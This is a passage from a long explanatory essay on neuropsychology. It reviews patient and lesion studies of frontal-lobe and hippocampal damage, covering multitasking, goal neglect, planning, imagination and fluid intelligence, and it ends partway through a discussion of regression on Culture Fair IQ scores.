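In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, E.V.R., who passed card sorting and almost every other test they gave him. He had been a successful accountant with a wife and two children. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large tumour from beneath his frontal lobes, and he lost much of the underside and lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex on both sides. Afterwards his IQ was well above average and his memory was good, but he could not keep a job because he was late and disorganised. He put his savings into a business with a partner whom others had warned him about, and went bankrupt. His marriage ended, he soon remarried, and the second marriage ended too. He could take two hours to get ready for work, and hours to choose a restaurant, as he compared the seating plans, menus and atmosphere of each.

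When researchers described social situations to E.V.R. and asked what a person should do, he gave sensible answers. He could suggest several ways to handle an awkward situation and predict what would follow from each, so he still knew how people ought to behave. But in the interview, the researchers told him there was a decision to make, and his answers had no consequences. In his own life, E.V.R. had to notice that he needed to decide, choose an option and act on it.

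Damasio proposed that patients like E.V.R. lack the bodily feelings that normally steer people away from a bad option before they have reasoned about it. This fits the gambling experiments, where people with similar damage hardly sweated before making risky choices. It would also explain why E.V.R. could compare restaurants for hours without coming to prefer one. If Damasio is right, E.V.R.'s main difficulty was choosing well rather than sticking to his choices.

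### Six tasks and a shopping trip

In most psychological tests, the examiner presents one task at a time, explains it, and says when to start and stop. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* points out that people who take such tests rarely have to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes, or to manage tasks that compete for their time. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, tried to measure what happens when people have to do this organising themselves. They studied three people with head injuries that had damaged the prefrontal cortex.

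One of their tests, the Six Elements Test, gives a person 15 minutes to work on six tasks: two sets each of dictating, doing arithmetic and writing down the names of pictures. The time is too short to finish everything. The aim is to score as many points as possible, and the early items in each set earn more than the later ones, so the best approach is to do some of each set. One rule forbids doing both sets of the same activity in succession. Each activity is easy by itself, but the test is hard because the person has to decide when to switch tasks.

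For the Multiple Errands Test, Shallice and Burgess sent people to a shopping street near the National Hospital in London. They had to buy items such as a brown loaf and a packet of fruit pastilles, collect some information and be at a set place at a set time. They also had to follow rules, such as spending as little money as possible.

All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests and typically spent too long on individual tasks. Yet all three did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two did well on a range of other tests of frontal lobe function. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could not bring an earlier intention back to mind after a delay unless something in front of them prompted it. For example, a woman who means to stop doing sums after two minutes may carry on because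 the next sum is in front of her and nothing reminds her to stop.

Three patients is a small sample, and severe head injuries often damage more of the brain than scans show. Tranel and colleagues (2007), in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, therefore gave very similar versions of both tests to people with better-defined lesions, mostly from strokes and operations on benign tumours. Nine had damage to the lower middle prefrontal cortex on both sides, as E.V.R. did, eight had damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex, and 17 had damage outside it. Twenty healthy people also took the tests.

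The patient groups did not differ significantly on card sorting. On the Six Elements Test, the nine patients with lower middle damage attempted an average of 3.7 tasks and the healthy people 4.9, but differences this large among the four groups would arise by chance about one time in eight. The results were clearer in the shopping mall, where participants had to make six purchases, find four pieces of information and check in once. The patients with lower middle damage left more of these tasks undone or unfinished than healthy people did. They also made more errors in total than either healthy people or patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex.

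Tranel and colleagues took these results to support their hypothesis that the lower middle region is the one that matters. That seems too strong, because the nine patients with damage there did not differ significantly in total errors from the eight with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex, though with groups this small, only a large difference would have been detectable. The results are better evidence that people who perform normally on desk tests can fail in a real shopping mall. It is harder to infer why they fail, since a shopper can go wrong by misunderstanding an errand, getting distracted, or visiting the shops in a poor order.

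### Goal neglect

Much shorter tasks can produce a similar failure. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, called it goal neglect, which means disregarding a task requirement despite having understood and remembered it. Anderson (2017), in *Binet's Error*, describes the main elements of their experiment.

In one test of goal neglect, pairs of letters or digits flash up rapidly on a screen, one character on the left and one on the right. The participant learns at the start which side to watch, and she has to read out the letters on that side and ignore the digits. Near the end of the sequence, a plus or minus sign appears between the two streams. A plus means that she should read from the right for the rest of the sequence, and a minus means the left. If she has been watching the left and sees a plus, she should switch to the right. A person with goal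 neglect keeps reading from the left, often in one sequence after another, even though she can correctly explain the plus sign when the researcher asks.

Participants have to show that they understand and remember the instructions, so misunderstanding cannot explain these errors. People with frontal damage do very badly on the task. Duncan and his colleagues also found goal neglect in some healthy people, so they could study it in larger groups.

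Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, tested 88 healthy adults on two tasks, each with five rules for which key to press in response to different displays of pictures and symbols. The researchers showed each rule with an example for 30 seconds, then questioned participants about all five, correcting them and starting again until they made no mistakes. After the task they asked about the rules again. They counted a rule as neglected if a person responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials that called for it. People neglected 28 percent of the rules but could still correctly state 65 percent of the ones they neglected, or about 18 percent of all the rules.

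Earlier experiments by the same group had shown that people neglected a given rule more often when the initial instructions contained more rules, even when they knew that they would not need the other rules in that part of the experiment. The difficulty therefore did not come only from having too much to do at once. Duncan and colleagues suggest that a person has to turn instructions into a mental programme that specifies what to do and when. A rule may fail to become part of this programme even though the person remembers it as a fact.

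This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A person who can state a rule afterwards may not have had it in mind during the task, since the question itself could have brought it back. Some rules were also harder to apply than others in the two seconds each display lasted. People neglected one rule 42 percent of the time and another only 19 percent, so part of what the researchers counted as neglect may have been trouble applying a rule quickly.

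The term "goal neglect" may also cover more than one failure. Cullen, Brennan and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect*, gave 18 people with brain injuries a simplified Six Elements Test and the Hotel Test, both of which require people to divide a limited time among several activities. If both tests measured the same ability well, people who did badly on one should have done badly on the other. The correlation between scores was only 0.39, but with so few patients, the true figure could lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.74.

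### The front of the frontal lobes

Several studies have linked trouble with tests like the Six Elements to the frontal pole, the foremost part of the prefrontal cortex. *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory* (Volle, Gonen-Yaacovi and colleagues, 2011) tested whether damage there impairs prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out an intention at the right time. The study compared 45 patients who had lesions in various brain regions with 107 healthy people.

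In one version of their experiment, participants saw two words at a time and pressed a key to show which was shorter. They also had to press the space bar whenever one of the words named an animal. In another version, they had to press the space bar every 30 seconds while judging words, and they could press a button to check a stopwatch on the screen. An animal word can serve as a reminder to press the space bar, but nothing appears on the screen when 30 seconds have passed. The researchers repeated both versions with pictures.

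Patients with damage to the right frontal pole did badly with both words and pictures when they had to act at a particular time, but not when they had to respond to animals. Separate tests ruled out problems with basic attention, holding back a response or following several instructions. These results agree well with what Shallice and Burgess had proposed 20 years earlier. The patients could act on an intention when they saw something that called for it, but had difficulty when they had to remember it unprompted.

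But the same patients were poor at judging how much time had passed. If 20 seconds felt like 30 to them, they would press too early without having forgotten anything. The stopwatch could correct such errors only if the patients knew when to look at it. Volle and colleagues accept that poor time estimation, trouble retrieving the intention, or both could explain the result.

Brain scans of healthy people provide some support for the idea that the frontal pole helps people act without a prompt. Cullen and colleagues scanned 12 adults who had to play each of four simple computer games twice in five minutes. In some runs the players decided when to change games, and in others a researcher told them to change about every 37 seconds. The outer part of the right frontal pole was more active just before changes the players chose than before changes they were told to make. Scans cannot show that the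 region is necessary for acting without a prompt, but together with the lesion results they make the explanation more convincing.

Another account is that the frontal pole maintains one goal while a person works on another. Dreher, Koechlin and colleagues tested this in *Damage to the Fronto-Polar Cortex Is Associated with Impaired Multitasking* (2008), using letters from the word "tablet", which appeared one at a time in capitals or lower case. In the simplest condition, people judged whether each capital letter came straight after the previous capital in the word, and ignored the lower-case letters between them. In the multitasking condition, they had to judge the lower-case letters as well. After a capital T, for example, a person might judge three lower-case letters before seeing a capital A. To answer correctly, she had to remember the T.

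Seven patients with frontal pole damage made more errors than healthy people overall, but their disadvantage was not significantly greater in the multitasking condition than in the others. The main evidence for the theory was that, among the six patients with damage on the left, those who had lost more of the left frontal pole made more multitasking errors, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.65 and not statistically significant in another condition, which required people to switch between judgements but not to keep one waiting. With only six patients, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that these patients had specifically lost the ability to keep a goal waiting.

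Roca and colleagues (2011), in *The role of Area 10 (BA10) in human multitasking and in social cognition*, compared frontal patients with and without damage to the frontal pole. Only the patients with frontal pole damage did worse than healthy people on multitasking. They also had trouble with difficult judgements about other people's thoughts and feelings. The other patients did worse than healthy people on inhibition and abstract reasoning, so multitasking probably doesn't fail simply because executive functions in general have declined. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* describes a finding that fits this pattern. Loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, accounts for frontal patients' poor card sorting but not for their poor multitasking.

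The findings differ on which side matters. Dreher and colleagues found their correlation on the left and suggested that this was because their task used letters. But Volle and colleagues found a deficit after damage on the right with both words and pictures, and Roca and colleagues' multitasking results were also linked to damage on the right. The evidence that the frontal pole contributes to this kind of behaviour is stronger than the evidence that one side of it does. Volle and colleagues quote an earlier study of 60 patients, which concluded that people with damage in this area "did not do what they intended to do", although they could form a plan and say afterwards what they should have done.

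### How a known goal loses control

A person may know a goal but fail to act on it because it fades while she is doing something else. Shallice and Burgess used this to explain why their patients kept working on one task when they should have moved on. In *Attention, intelligence and the frontal lobes*, Duncan (1995) linked such failures to situations that are new or that offer only weak prompts to act. For example, when a cook is chopping onions, nothing about the onions reminds her to turn down the oven. An alert at the right moment can help some patients.

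Sometimes a person's surroundings trigger a different action. In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described utilization behaviour in people with frontal damage. When he put a glass and a jug of water in front of them, they poured themselves a drink without being asked. When he gave a patient one pair of spectacles after another, the patient might put on each new pair over the last. These people knew how to use the objects but had no reason to use them then.

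Some of Lhermitte's patients said they thought he wanted them to use the objects, which was a reasonable assumption when a doctor had handed them over. Tim Shallice and colleagues answered this objection in 1989 by describing a patient who picked up and used nearby objects while he was supposed to be doing unrelated tests. The behaviour may require more widespread damage, however, because in a later comparison people with damage confined to the frontal cortex showed it no more often than healthy people did.

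A patient can also know an explicit rule and break it anyway. The MIT Press Reader's *A Tale About the Frontal Lobes as Told by a Neurologist* retells a case from a book by a neurologist named Benson. Doctors who had to limit a frontal patient's water intake told him not to drink any water or go near the water fountain. Within minutes he was drinking at the fountain. He had not forgotten the rule, because when asked what he had just been told, he immediately repeated the instruction correctly. Thirst may have contributed, so the sight of the fountain may not fully explain his behavior.

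Other patients do not start the action at all. Doctors call a marked loss of initiative "apathy". It often follows damage to the medial frontal lobes, the surfaces that face each other across the middle of the brain. In the most severe form, akinetic mutism, a person is awake but hardly moves or speaks. In 1983, Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who was in this state after a stroke damaged her left medial frontal lobe. When she recovered, she said she had not spoken because she had nothing to say, and that nothing had seemed to matter.

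Her account suggests that she no longer wanted anything enough to act. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described people who seem closer to wanting something and failing to do it. They had damage to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures connected to the frontal lobes. Left alone, they might sit for hours doing nothing, but they could do a complicated task well when someone asked them to.

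A patient's failure to post a letter doesn't show which of these things went wrong, but what she did instead can help identify it. If the goal faded, she probably carried on with whatever she was doing before. If an object captured her attention, she may have started using it. If she is apathetic, she may have stayed in her chair. Her response to a prompt is also a clue, but an ambiguous one, because being told to post the letter might help whether she had lost track of it or had not felt moved to get up.

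Card sorting is an intermediate case. The patient is doing the right task and nothing new has distracted him, but he still sorts by a rule that was correct until recently. E.V.R. does not fit neatly either, because many of his worst failures were bad decisions that he carried out. The three descriptions are therefore useful for saying how a known goal can stop controlling behaviour, but they don't prove that the brain has three corresponding parts. They come mostly from different patients tested in different ways, and one lesion can cause more than one of these problems.

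### Large lesions and good recoveries

Not everyone with extensive frontal damage has such trouble. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* (de Freitas, Monteiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a Brazilian construction worker who was followed for nine years. In August 2012, when he was 24, a steel bar more than two and a half metres long fell from the fifth floor of a building and went through the right side of his head. The injury affected about 11 percent of his brain's mass, mainly in the right frontal lobe. He left hospital after 15 days and went back to work on a construction site in November. He worked normally for about nine months, then stopped after an epileptic seizure.

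E.L. later scored normally on tests of reasoning, card sorting and planning, and on the Iowa Gambling Task, but he had deficits on some other tests, including several memory tests and a timed test of joining numbers in order. Since E.V.R. also passed most standard tests, we can't conclude from E.L.'s scores alone that he had escaped the same problems. His months back at work are better evidence, although a foreman and a fixed working day provide much of the organisation that he would have to supply himself on a shopping trip.

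E.L. may have recovered well partly because the bar spared most of his left frontal lobe, whereas E.V.R. had damage on both sides. To test whether the left side was compensating, De Freitas and colleagues briefly disrupted it with magnetic pulses, and E.L. then did worse on tests of executive function. This suggests that he was relying on his left frontal lobe. It doesn't prove that the left side had taken over work that the right side used to do, because healthy people can also do worse when pulses disrupt their frontal lobes.

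## Is planning a single ability, and does it need memory?

Some frontal patients who failed at multitasking could make a plan and explain it afterwards, but other people with brain damage have trouble making one. Planning involves searching through possible futures and evaluating where they lead. A traveller choosing between two trains has to work out where each would get her by noon, then decide where she would rather be. She also needs to know the timetable, either from memory or by having it in front of her.

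In 1982 Tim Shallice published a planning test called the Tower of London. Three coloured balls sit on three pegs, which can hold three balls, two balls and one ball. The player sees a target arrangement and has to reach it in as few moves as possible, moving one ball at a time. Shallice found that people with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere did worst. McCormick and colleagues mention a later computerised version in which people with prefrontal damage needed more attempts than healthy people.

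Suppose the target has a red ball on top of a blue one on the tallest peg, and the red ball is already on that peg by itself. The blue ball has to go underneath, so the player must take the red ball off, put the blue one on, and put the red one back. A patient who gets this wrong may not have looked three moves ahead. He may have looked ahead but judged each position by how much it resembled the target, so that taking the red ball off seemed like a step backwards. Or he may have found the right sequence and forgotten it halfway through. All three failures lead to extra moves, and the score doesn't distinguish them. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of both the Tower of London and the shopping errands.

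### Scoring each stage

One remedy is to break a task into stages and score each one. Burgess (2000), in *The cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates of multitasking*, did this with 60 people with well-defined brain lesions and 60 controls of similar age and IQ. The test required them to juggle several tasks, and it separately measured how well they learned and remembered the rules, how good their plan was, how closely they followed it, and how well they later remembered what they had done.

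Damage to different brain areas was associated with trouble at different stages. People with damage around the left posterior cingulate, a strip of cortex on the inner surface towards the back of the brain, did badly on every measure except planning. So did people with damage to a bundle of fibres connecting the back parts of the two hemispheres. People with damage near the left anterior cingulate, further forward, also had trouble remembering the rules after a delay. People with damage to the inner and foremost parts of the left frontal lobe, especially the frontal pole, broke rules and failed to switch tasks. People with damage to the upper outer part of the right prefrontal cortex made poor plans.

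Burgess also used structural equation modelling to test a theory of how these abilities fit together. Researchers using this method propose a few underlying abilities, specify which scores each one affects and which abilities depend on others, and check how well this model reproduces the correlations among the observed scores. The results supported a model with three abilities: planning, prospective memory, and retrospective memory, which here means remembering the rules and one's own actions. In this model, planning and prospective memory both depend on retrospective memory.

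If this is right, planning is separable from memory but still depends on it. A person can remember every rule and still plan badly. But someone who has forgotten that the post office closes at noon may put it last on her list, which makes a bad plan even if her planning ability is intact. A researcher who looked only at the list could not tell whether she had forgotten the closing time or had remembered it and ordered the errands poorly, so the researcher has to check what she remembers before measuring how well she plans.

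One lesion result does not fit this model well. Patients with damage around the left posterior cingulate remembered the rules poorly, which should have made their plans worse, but their plans did not suffer. They may have remembered enough to plan with, or the planning score may have been too coarse to detect a small loss. The statistical model cannot settle the matter, because a different arrangement of the same abilities might reproduce the correlations about as well.

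### Four in a row

Holton and colleagues tried to identify the component parts of planning. They tested ten patients with damage to the lower middle (ventromedial) part of the prefrontal cortex, eight patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 30 healthy people of similar age. Everyone played a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The board allows about 12 million billion positions, so nobody can consider them all. Each person played 40 games against computer opponents, which became stronger or weaker depending on the results.

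The patients with lower middle damage played worse than both other groups. Their median rating was about 100 points below that of the patients with other lesions. On the standard scale for such ratings, a player with a 100-point advantage should take about 64 percent of the points. But in the larger pool of patients from which nearly all the players came, the two lesion groups had similar scores on ordinary tests of working memory, reasoning and verbal fluency.

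To find out why the patients lost, the researchers fitted a computer model of planning to each person's moves. The model evaluates a position by counting useful patterns, such as two or three pieces in a row with room to make four. When black is to move, the value of the position for black is

V = w₀ × (central position) + C × Σ wᵢ × (black's patterns of type i) − Σ wᵢ × (white's patterns of type i) + noise.

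Each weight w reflects how much the player values that kind of pattern, and C increases the value of patterns that belong to the player about to move. Suppose black has two open pairs and white has one, each pair has a weight of 1, and C is 1.5. If we ignore noise and central position, the board is worth 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2 to black when it is black's turn. When it is white's turn, C applies to white's pair instead, and the value to black falls to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

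The model then searches by evaluating every legal move, finding the line of play that is most promising if both sides choose their best moves, and extending that line by one move. It drops moves that look much worse than the best one. After each round there is some chance that it stops and plays the move that now looks best. The model can also miss a pattern, as a person might fail to notice that the opponent has three in a row.

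The researchers used each person's fitted model to calculate how many moves ahead it searched on average (its depth), how closely its evaluations matched the true values of positions, and how often it overlooked patterns. The published test statistics give the chance that a randomly chosen patient with lower middle damage did worse than a randomly chosen member of another group. That chance would be 50 percent if the two groups did not differ.

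| Chance that the patient with lower middle damage… | Compared with patients with other lesions | Compared with healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| played less well | 83% | 76% |
| overlooked more patterns | 90% | 82% |
| searched less far ahead | 81% | 66% |
| evaluated positions less well | 71% | 65% |

The patients with lower middle damage showed their clearest loss in noticing what was on the board, doing significantly worse than both healthy people and patients with other lesions. They also searched significantly less far ahead than patients with other lesions, but not than healthy people. Their evaluations were not significantly worse than those of either group. This is only weak evidence that they had lost some of their ability to search but kept their ability to evaluate, because they were about as far behind healthy people in evaluation as in search depth. Overlooking a pattern also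 makes evaluation less accurate, since a player who knows that three in a row is dangerous will still misjudge the position if he doesn't see the three.

Holton and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Patients with more damage inside the lower middle region played worse, while total lesion size made no significant difference. Adjusting for age and education left the main results unchanged. But the researchers could not tell why the patients overlooked patterns. The patients may not have looked at the important squares, or they may have looked but failed to take everything into account when choosing a move.

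### Two steps ahead

The same researchers gave a simpler test, the Two-Step task, to 30 patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, 19 patients with other lesions and 20 healthy people. The player chooses one of two colours, which leads to one of two pairs of shapes, and then chooses a shape from that pair. Each colour leads to its usual pair three times out of four and to the other pair otherwise. One of the four shapes gives a reward 80 percent of the time, and the others do so about 8 percent of the time. The good shape changes every 32 turns.

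Suppose a player chooses blue, which usually leads to a circle and a square but this time leads to a star and a triangle. She picks the star and wins. If she repeats whatever came before a win, which psychologists call a model-free strategy, she will choose blue again. If she uses what she knows about which shapes each colour usually leads to, a model-based strategy, she will switch to the other colour, because it usually leads to the star.

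No group showed significant signs of model-based choice, and the groups did not differ. People in all three groups slowed down after an unusual result, which shows that they had learned how the colours led to the shapes, but they did not seem to use this knowledge when choosing a colour. Older people often score low on this kind of planning. Planning also earns little more than the model-free strategy in such tasks, so players may not have found it worth the effort. Because the healthy participants showed no significant signs of planning either, the lack of a difference between the groups does not show that the patients can plan two steps ahead.

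Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, had more success with a version in which players chose spaceships that flew to planets and then chose among the aliens there. They tested 19 healthy people and 19 patients who had had the front of one temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy, including on average more than half of the hippocampus on that side. The healthy people mixed the two strategies fairly evenly, while the patients leaned towards the model-free one. In one analysis the patients' model-free learning was stronger than that of the healthy people, so they were not just choosing more erratically. The patients also won about as many rewards as the healthy people.

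Patients who had lost more of the right hippocampus planned less, even after the researchers adjusted for total lesion size. But the surgeons had also removed neighbouring tissue, in a similar pattern across patients, and years of epilepsy may have affected the rest of the brain. Vikbladh and colleagues therefore call the link to the hippocampus itself tentative.

The hippocampus may matter here because the players thought of the task as a kind of map. Healthy people who better remembered where objects lay relative to the walls of a virtual arena also planned more in the spaceship game, and this relationship was weaker in the patients. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a brain-scanning study, is consistent with this explanation. Its version of the task involved travel between planets, and it found clear signals of model-based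 choice in the hippocampus. Earlier studies that used abstract shapes and no story had not found reliable signals there.

Even if losing hippocampal tissue makes people's choices less model-based, they may not have lost the ability to search. Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, propose that the hippocampus stores a predictive map, which records how often each situation leads to each of the others. A person can then value an option without imagining the steps one by one. In the task with colours and shapes, the map would record that blue leads to one pair of shapes 75 percent of the time and to the other pair 25 percent. If the good shape is in blue's usual pair, choosing blue is worth an average of 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.08, or 0.62 rewards per turn, and choosing the other colour is worth 0.25 × 0.80 +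 0.75 × 0.08, or 0.26. When the good shape moves, the person only has to redo the sum with the new reward probabilities. Someone without this map would look like a poor planner on the Two-Step task, even if she could still think several moves ahead in a board game.

### Picturing what is not there

K.C., who could not imagine events in his own future, had damage in several parts of his brain. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested five amnesic people with damage mainly in the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, and ten healthy people. They asked everyone to imagine and describe ten scenes in as much detail as possible. Seven were ordinary settings such as a beach, a museum and a market, and three were events that might happen to them, such as next Christmas.

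The patients averaged 27.5 on a scale of richness from 0 to 60, and the healthy people averaged 45.1. The patients mentioned fewer objects, feelings and actions, and they said less than half as much about where things were. Afterwards they tended to agree that they had imagined a collection of separate images, not a whole scene. One patient did no better when he was given relevant pictures, sounds and smells for further scenes. This suggests that he had more trouble putting the parts of a scene together than thinking of them.

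In contrast, Larry Squire and colleagues found in 2010 that their patients with hippocampal damage imagined future events about as well as healthy people did. Mullally and Maguire object in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (2014) that those patients had only mild memory problems and were not really amnesic. Squire's group later suggested that amnesia itself may cause much of the poor performance in other studies, because a patient who digresses while describing a scene may forget what she was describing.

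Hassabis and colleagues tried to guard against this by giving patients a written reminder of the scene and having the examiner check that they had not forgotten the task. The patients also did not repeat themselves, as people might if they kept forgetting what they had already said. Mullally and Maguire also point to amnesic patients who told detailed stories about drawings but could not describe imagined events well. That is weaker evidence against Squire's explanation, because having a drawing in front of them also reminds patients what the story is about.

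P01, one of the five patients in the 2007 study, imagined scenes as well as healthy people although he was severely amnesic. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) compared him with Jon, who had been amnesic since childhood and could also imagine scenes. Both men had lost about half the volume of each hippocampus, and brain scans showed activity in what remained. *Shaping the Space*, which argues that people need the hippocampus to form mental images, attributes their ability to this remaining tissue. That may be correct, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since very few patients have lost the whole hippocampus. The two cases do show that a person can lose most of his memory for events and still be able to imagine new ones.

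People can also think about alternatives without picturing them. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, asked people with hippocampal damage how events might have gone differently. The patients could reorder events, add or remove parts, and arrive at plausible alternatives about as well as healthy people, though they tended to avoid alternatives that required imagining a spatial layout. These abilities are much of what planning requires. The amnesic patient M.S. likewise worked out his rule for the Tower of Hanoi with the discs in front of him. These cases suggest that planning doesn't always need episodic memory or vivid imagery, though it does need working memory and knowledge of the situation. Planning next week's journey is harder for an amnesic person because little of the information it depends on is in view.

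### Slow decisions about snacks

Hippocampal damage can also affect choices that seem to require no planning. In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019) asked six amnesic patients and 14 healthy people to choose between familiar foods. Everyone had first bid on each food in an auction to show how much they valued it. For comparison, they also judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was mostly blue or mostly yellow.

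The patients judged the dots as quickly and accurately as the healthy people. But they took almost twice as long to choose between foods, and their choices were less consistent with the values they had given. They still usually chose the food they had valued more highly, so they had not forgotten what they liked. Bakkour and colleagues suggest that a person deciding between an apple and a chocolate bar calls up reasons for each, perhaps by imagining eating them, and that the patients kept trying to do this with little success.

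The comparison with the dots makes general slowness unlikely, but the data don't fully support the explanation. Nobody measured what the patients were thinking about, and their damage extended beyond the hippocampus. Some of the inconsistency could also have come from the auction, if the patients' valuations were less stable to begin with, though that would not obviously explain why they were so slow. People with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex also make inconsistent choices between familiar options, but they are not slow, so the two injuries seem to disrupt these choices in different ways.

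### Hippocampal and lower middle prefrontal damage compared

People with damage to the lower middle prefrontal cortex or the inner temporal lobes give poor accounts of past events in their lives and of events that might happen to them. McCormick and colleagues argue that the causes differ. In one study they review, patients with the prefrontal damage could describe a single moment from a past or future event in as much detail as healthy people, but patients with the temporal lobe damage could not. When asked to describe a whole event, the patients with prefrontal damage tended to describe only one scene, such as a dinner, without what came before or after it.

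The two groups also get lost in different ways. T.T., a retired London taxi driver with hippocampal damage, could find his way through a virtual London along the main roads but got lost when he had to use side streets. L.G., who had lower middle prefrontal damage, set off correctly from the centre of his town towards his workplace, then turned towards a place where he had worked for 25 years. When he got there, he could say where he should have been. Frequent reminders of his destination kept him on course. T.T. seems to have had trouble working out the route, and L.G. had trouble sticking to it.

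The effects differ more sharply when people have to weigh one outcome against another. People with lower middle frontal damage are more likely than others to take £5 now over £15 in a week. People with hippocampal damage generally choose as healthy people do, and so did K.C. Healthy people become more willing to wait if they first picture how they would spend the later money, for example at a theatre in two months, but hippocampal patients did not become more willing when they tried this.

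Patients with lower middle frontal damage and patients with hippocampal damage have tended to respond to moral dilemmas in opposite ways. When the only way to save several people is to kill one person with one's own hands, the frontal patients approve of the killing more often than healthy people do, and they decide faster. In a study by McCormick and colleagues, hippocampal patients approved of such killings less often than healthy people did. They also sweated more and said they had followed their instincts. However, few studies have examined hippocampal patients' moral choices, and K.C. does not fit the pattern because he put the good of the many first.

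McCormick and colleagues tentatively propose that the hippocampus builds individual scenes, while the lower middle prefrontal cortex starts this process and links the scenes into a sequence. Reports of people's idle thoughts provide some support. Patients with damage to this prefrontal area mind-wander less than healthy people, and think less about the future when they do. Patients with hippocampal damage mind-wander as often as healthy people, but their thoughts are mostly verbal and about the present.

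The proposal could also explain why patients with lower middle damage search less far ahead in a board game, since looking ahead means imagining one position after another. But it doesn't explain their most obvious failing in that game, which was overlooking pieces on the board in front of them.

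## Is problem solving a separate part or a general capacity behind the others?

E.V.R. could no longer run his own life after his operation, although his IQ was well above average. Milner's left frontal patients also scored well, and researchers have described such cases since at least the 1940s. They are puzzling because, if people use intelligence to deal with unfamiliar problems, an injury this disabling should lower their scores.

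John Duncan argued that ordinary IQ tests mix fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, with crystallised intelligence, which is what a person has already learned, such as vocabulary. The Wechsler scale, the standard IQ test for adults, combines scores on subtests of both kinds, and someone who knew what "reluctant" meant before a stroke will often still know it afterwards. In 1995 Duncan and two colleagues compared patients' Wechsler scores with their scores on the Culture Fair, a set of puzzles about geometrical shapes. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) recounts that three frontal patients had a large gap between the two scores, while five patients with damage elsewhere did not.

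A larger study supports Duncan's view that frontal damage lowers fluid intelligence. Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, tested 44 frontal patients and 33 healthy people. Their reading of irregular words suggested that both groups had started with an average IQ of about 110. On the Culture Fair test, the patients averaged 91 and the healthy people 104.

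This explains how a normal IQ can hide a real loss, but only partly explains the patients' difficulties in daily life, because many people who score 91 hold down jobs and keep appointments.

### The multiple-demand network

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, which he called *g*, contributes to every mental task. He wanted to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Tests of fluid intelligence are the best single predictors of how well a person will do across many tests.

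Duncan suggested a physical basis for this. In brain scans, much the same regions become more active when many kinds of task are made harder, including perception, memory and inhibition tasks. These regions, which he called the multiple-demand network, include parts of the outer and medial surfaces of the frontal lobes, the insula (a region folded in beneath them) and a strip of the parietal lobes further back. In monkeys, cells in corresponding frontal areas respond to different information depending on the task.

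Duncan proposes that the network divides a complex activity into steps and assembles what each step requires. In a typical puzzle, the shapes in a grid might vary in outline, shading and size. A person who tries to take in everything at once will probably fail, but each feature is easy to work out separately. Duncan and colleagues also connect fluid intelligence with working memory for task rules, which seems to fail in goal neglect.

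In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010) studied 80 people with lesions in various places to find out whether damage to the network lowers fluid intelligence. Damage to each part of the network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage outside it did not. This could explain why a 2008 study by Daniel Tranel and colleagues found no significant difference between frontal patients and others on a puzzle test, since a frontal lesion can miss the network and a parietal lesion can damage it.

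Cipolotti and colleagues challenged this with a much larger sample of 227 patients and 165 healthy people, who did 12 puzzles of increasing difficulty. Only frontal patients did worse than healthy people, and those with damage on the right did worst. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network made a difference.

That second result is weaker evidence against Duncan's theory than it looks. Of the 176 patients with usable scans, 153 had some damage in the network, leaving only 23 without any for comparison. The researchers also measured the extent of damage as the percentage of each lesion that lay inside the network, so a tiny lesion entirely within it would count as 100 percent, while a huge one that destroyed far more of the network might count as 30 percent.

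Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, measured the volume of network tissue that each of 32 patients had lost. Patients who had lost more tended to have lower Culture Fair scores, with a correlation of −0.53. Nine of the 32 had also been in Woolgar's study, but the correlation was still −0.39 without them. So the amount of damage to the network probably matters. But Cipolotti's results are a good reason to doubt that the network's frontal and parietal parts matter equally, since patients with damage outside the frontal lobes did as well as healthy people.

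### What remains after fluid intelligence

If fluid intelligence contributes to every task, a frontal patient may fail a test of planning or inhibition without having lost any specific ability to plan or inhibit. Roca and colleagues checked for this by removing statistically what fluid intelligence predicts. In simplified form, they fitted

score = a + b × (Culture Fair IQ) + d × (1 for a patient, 0 for a healthy person).

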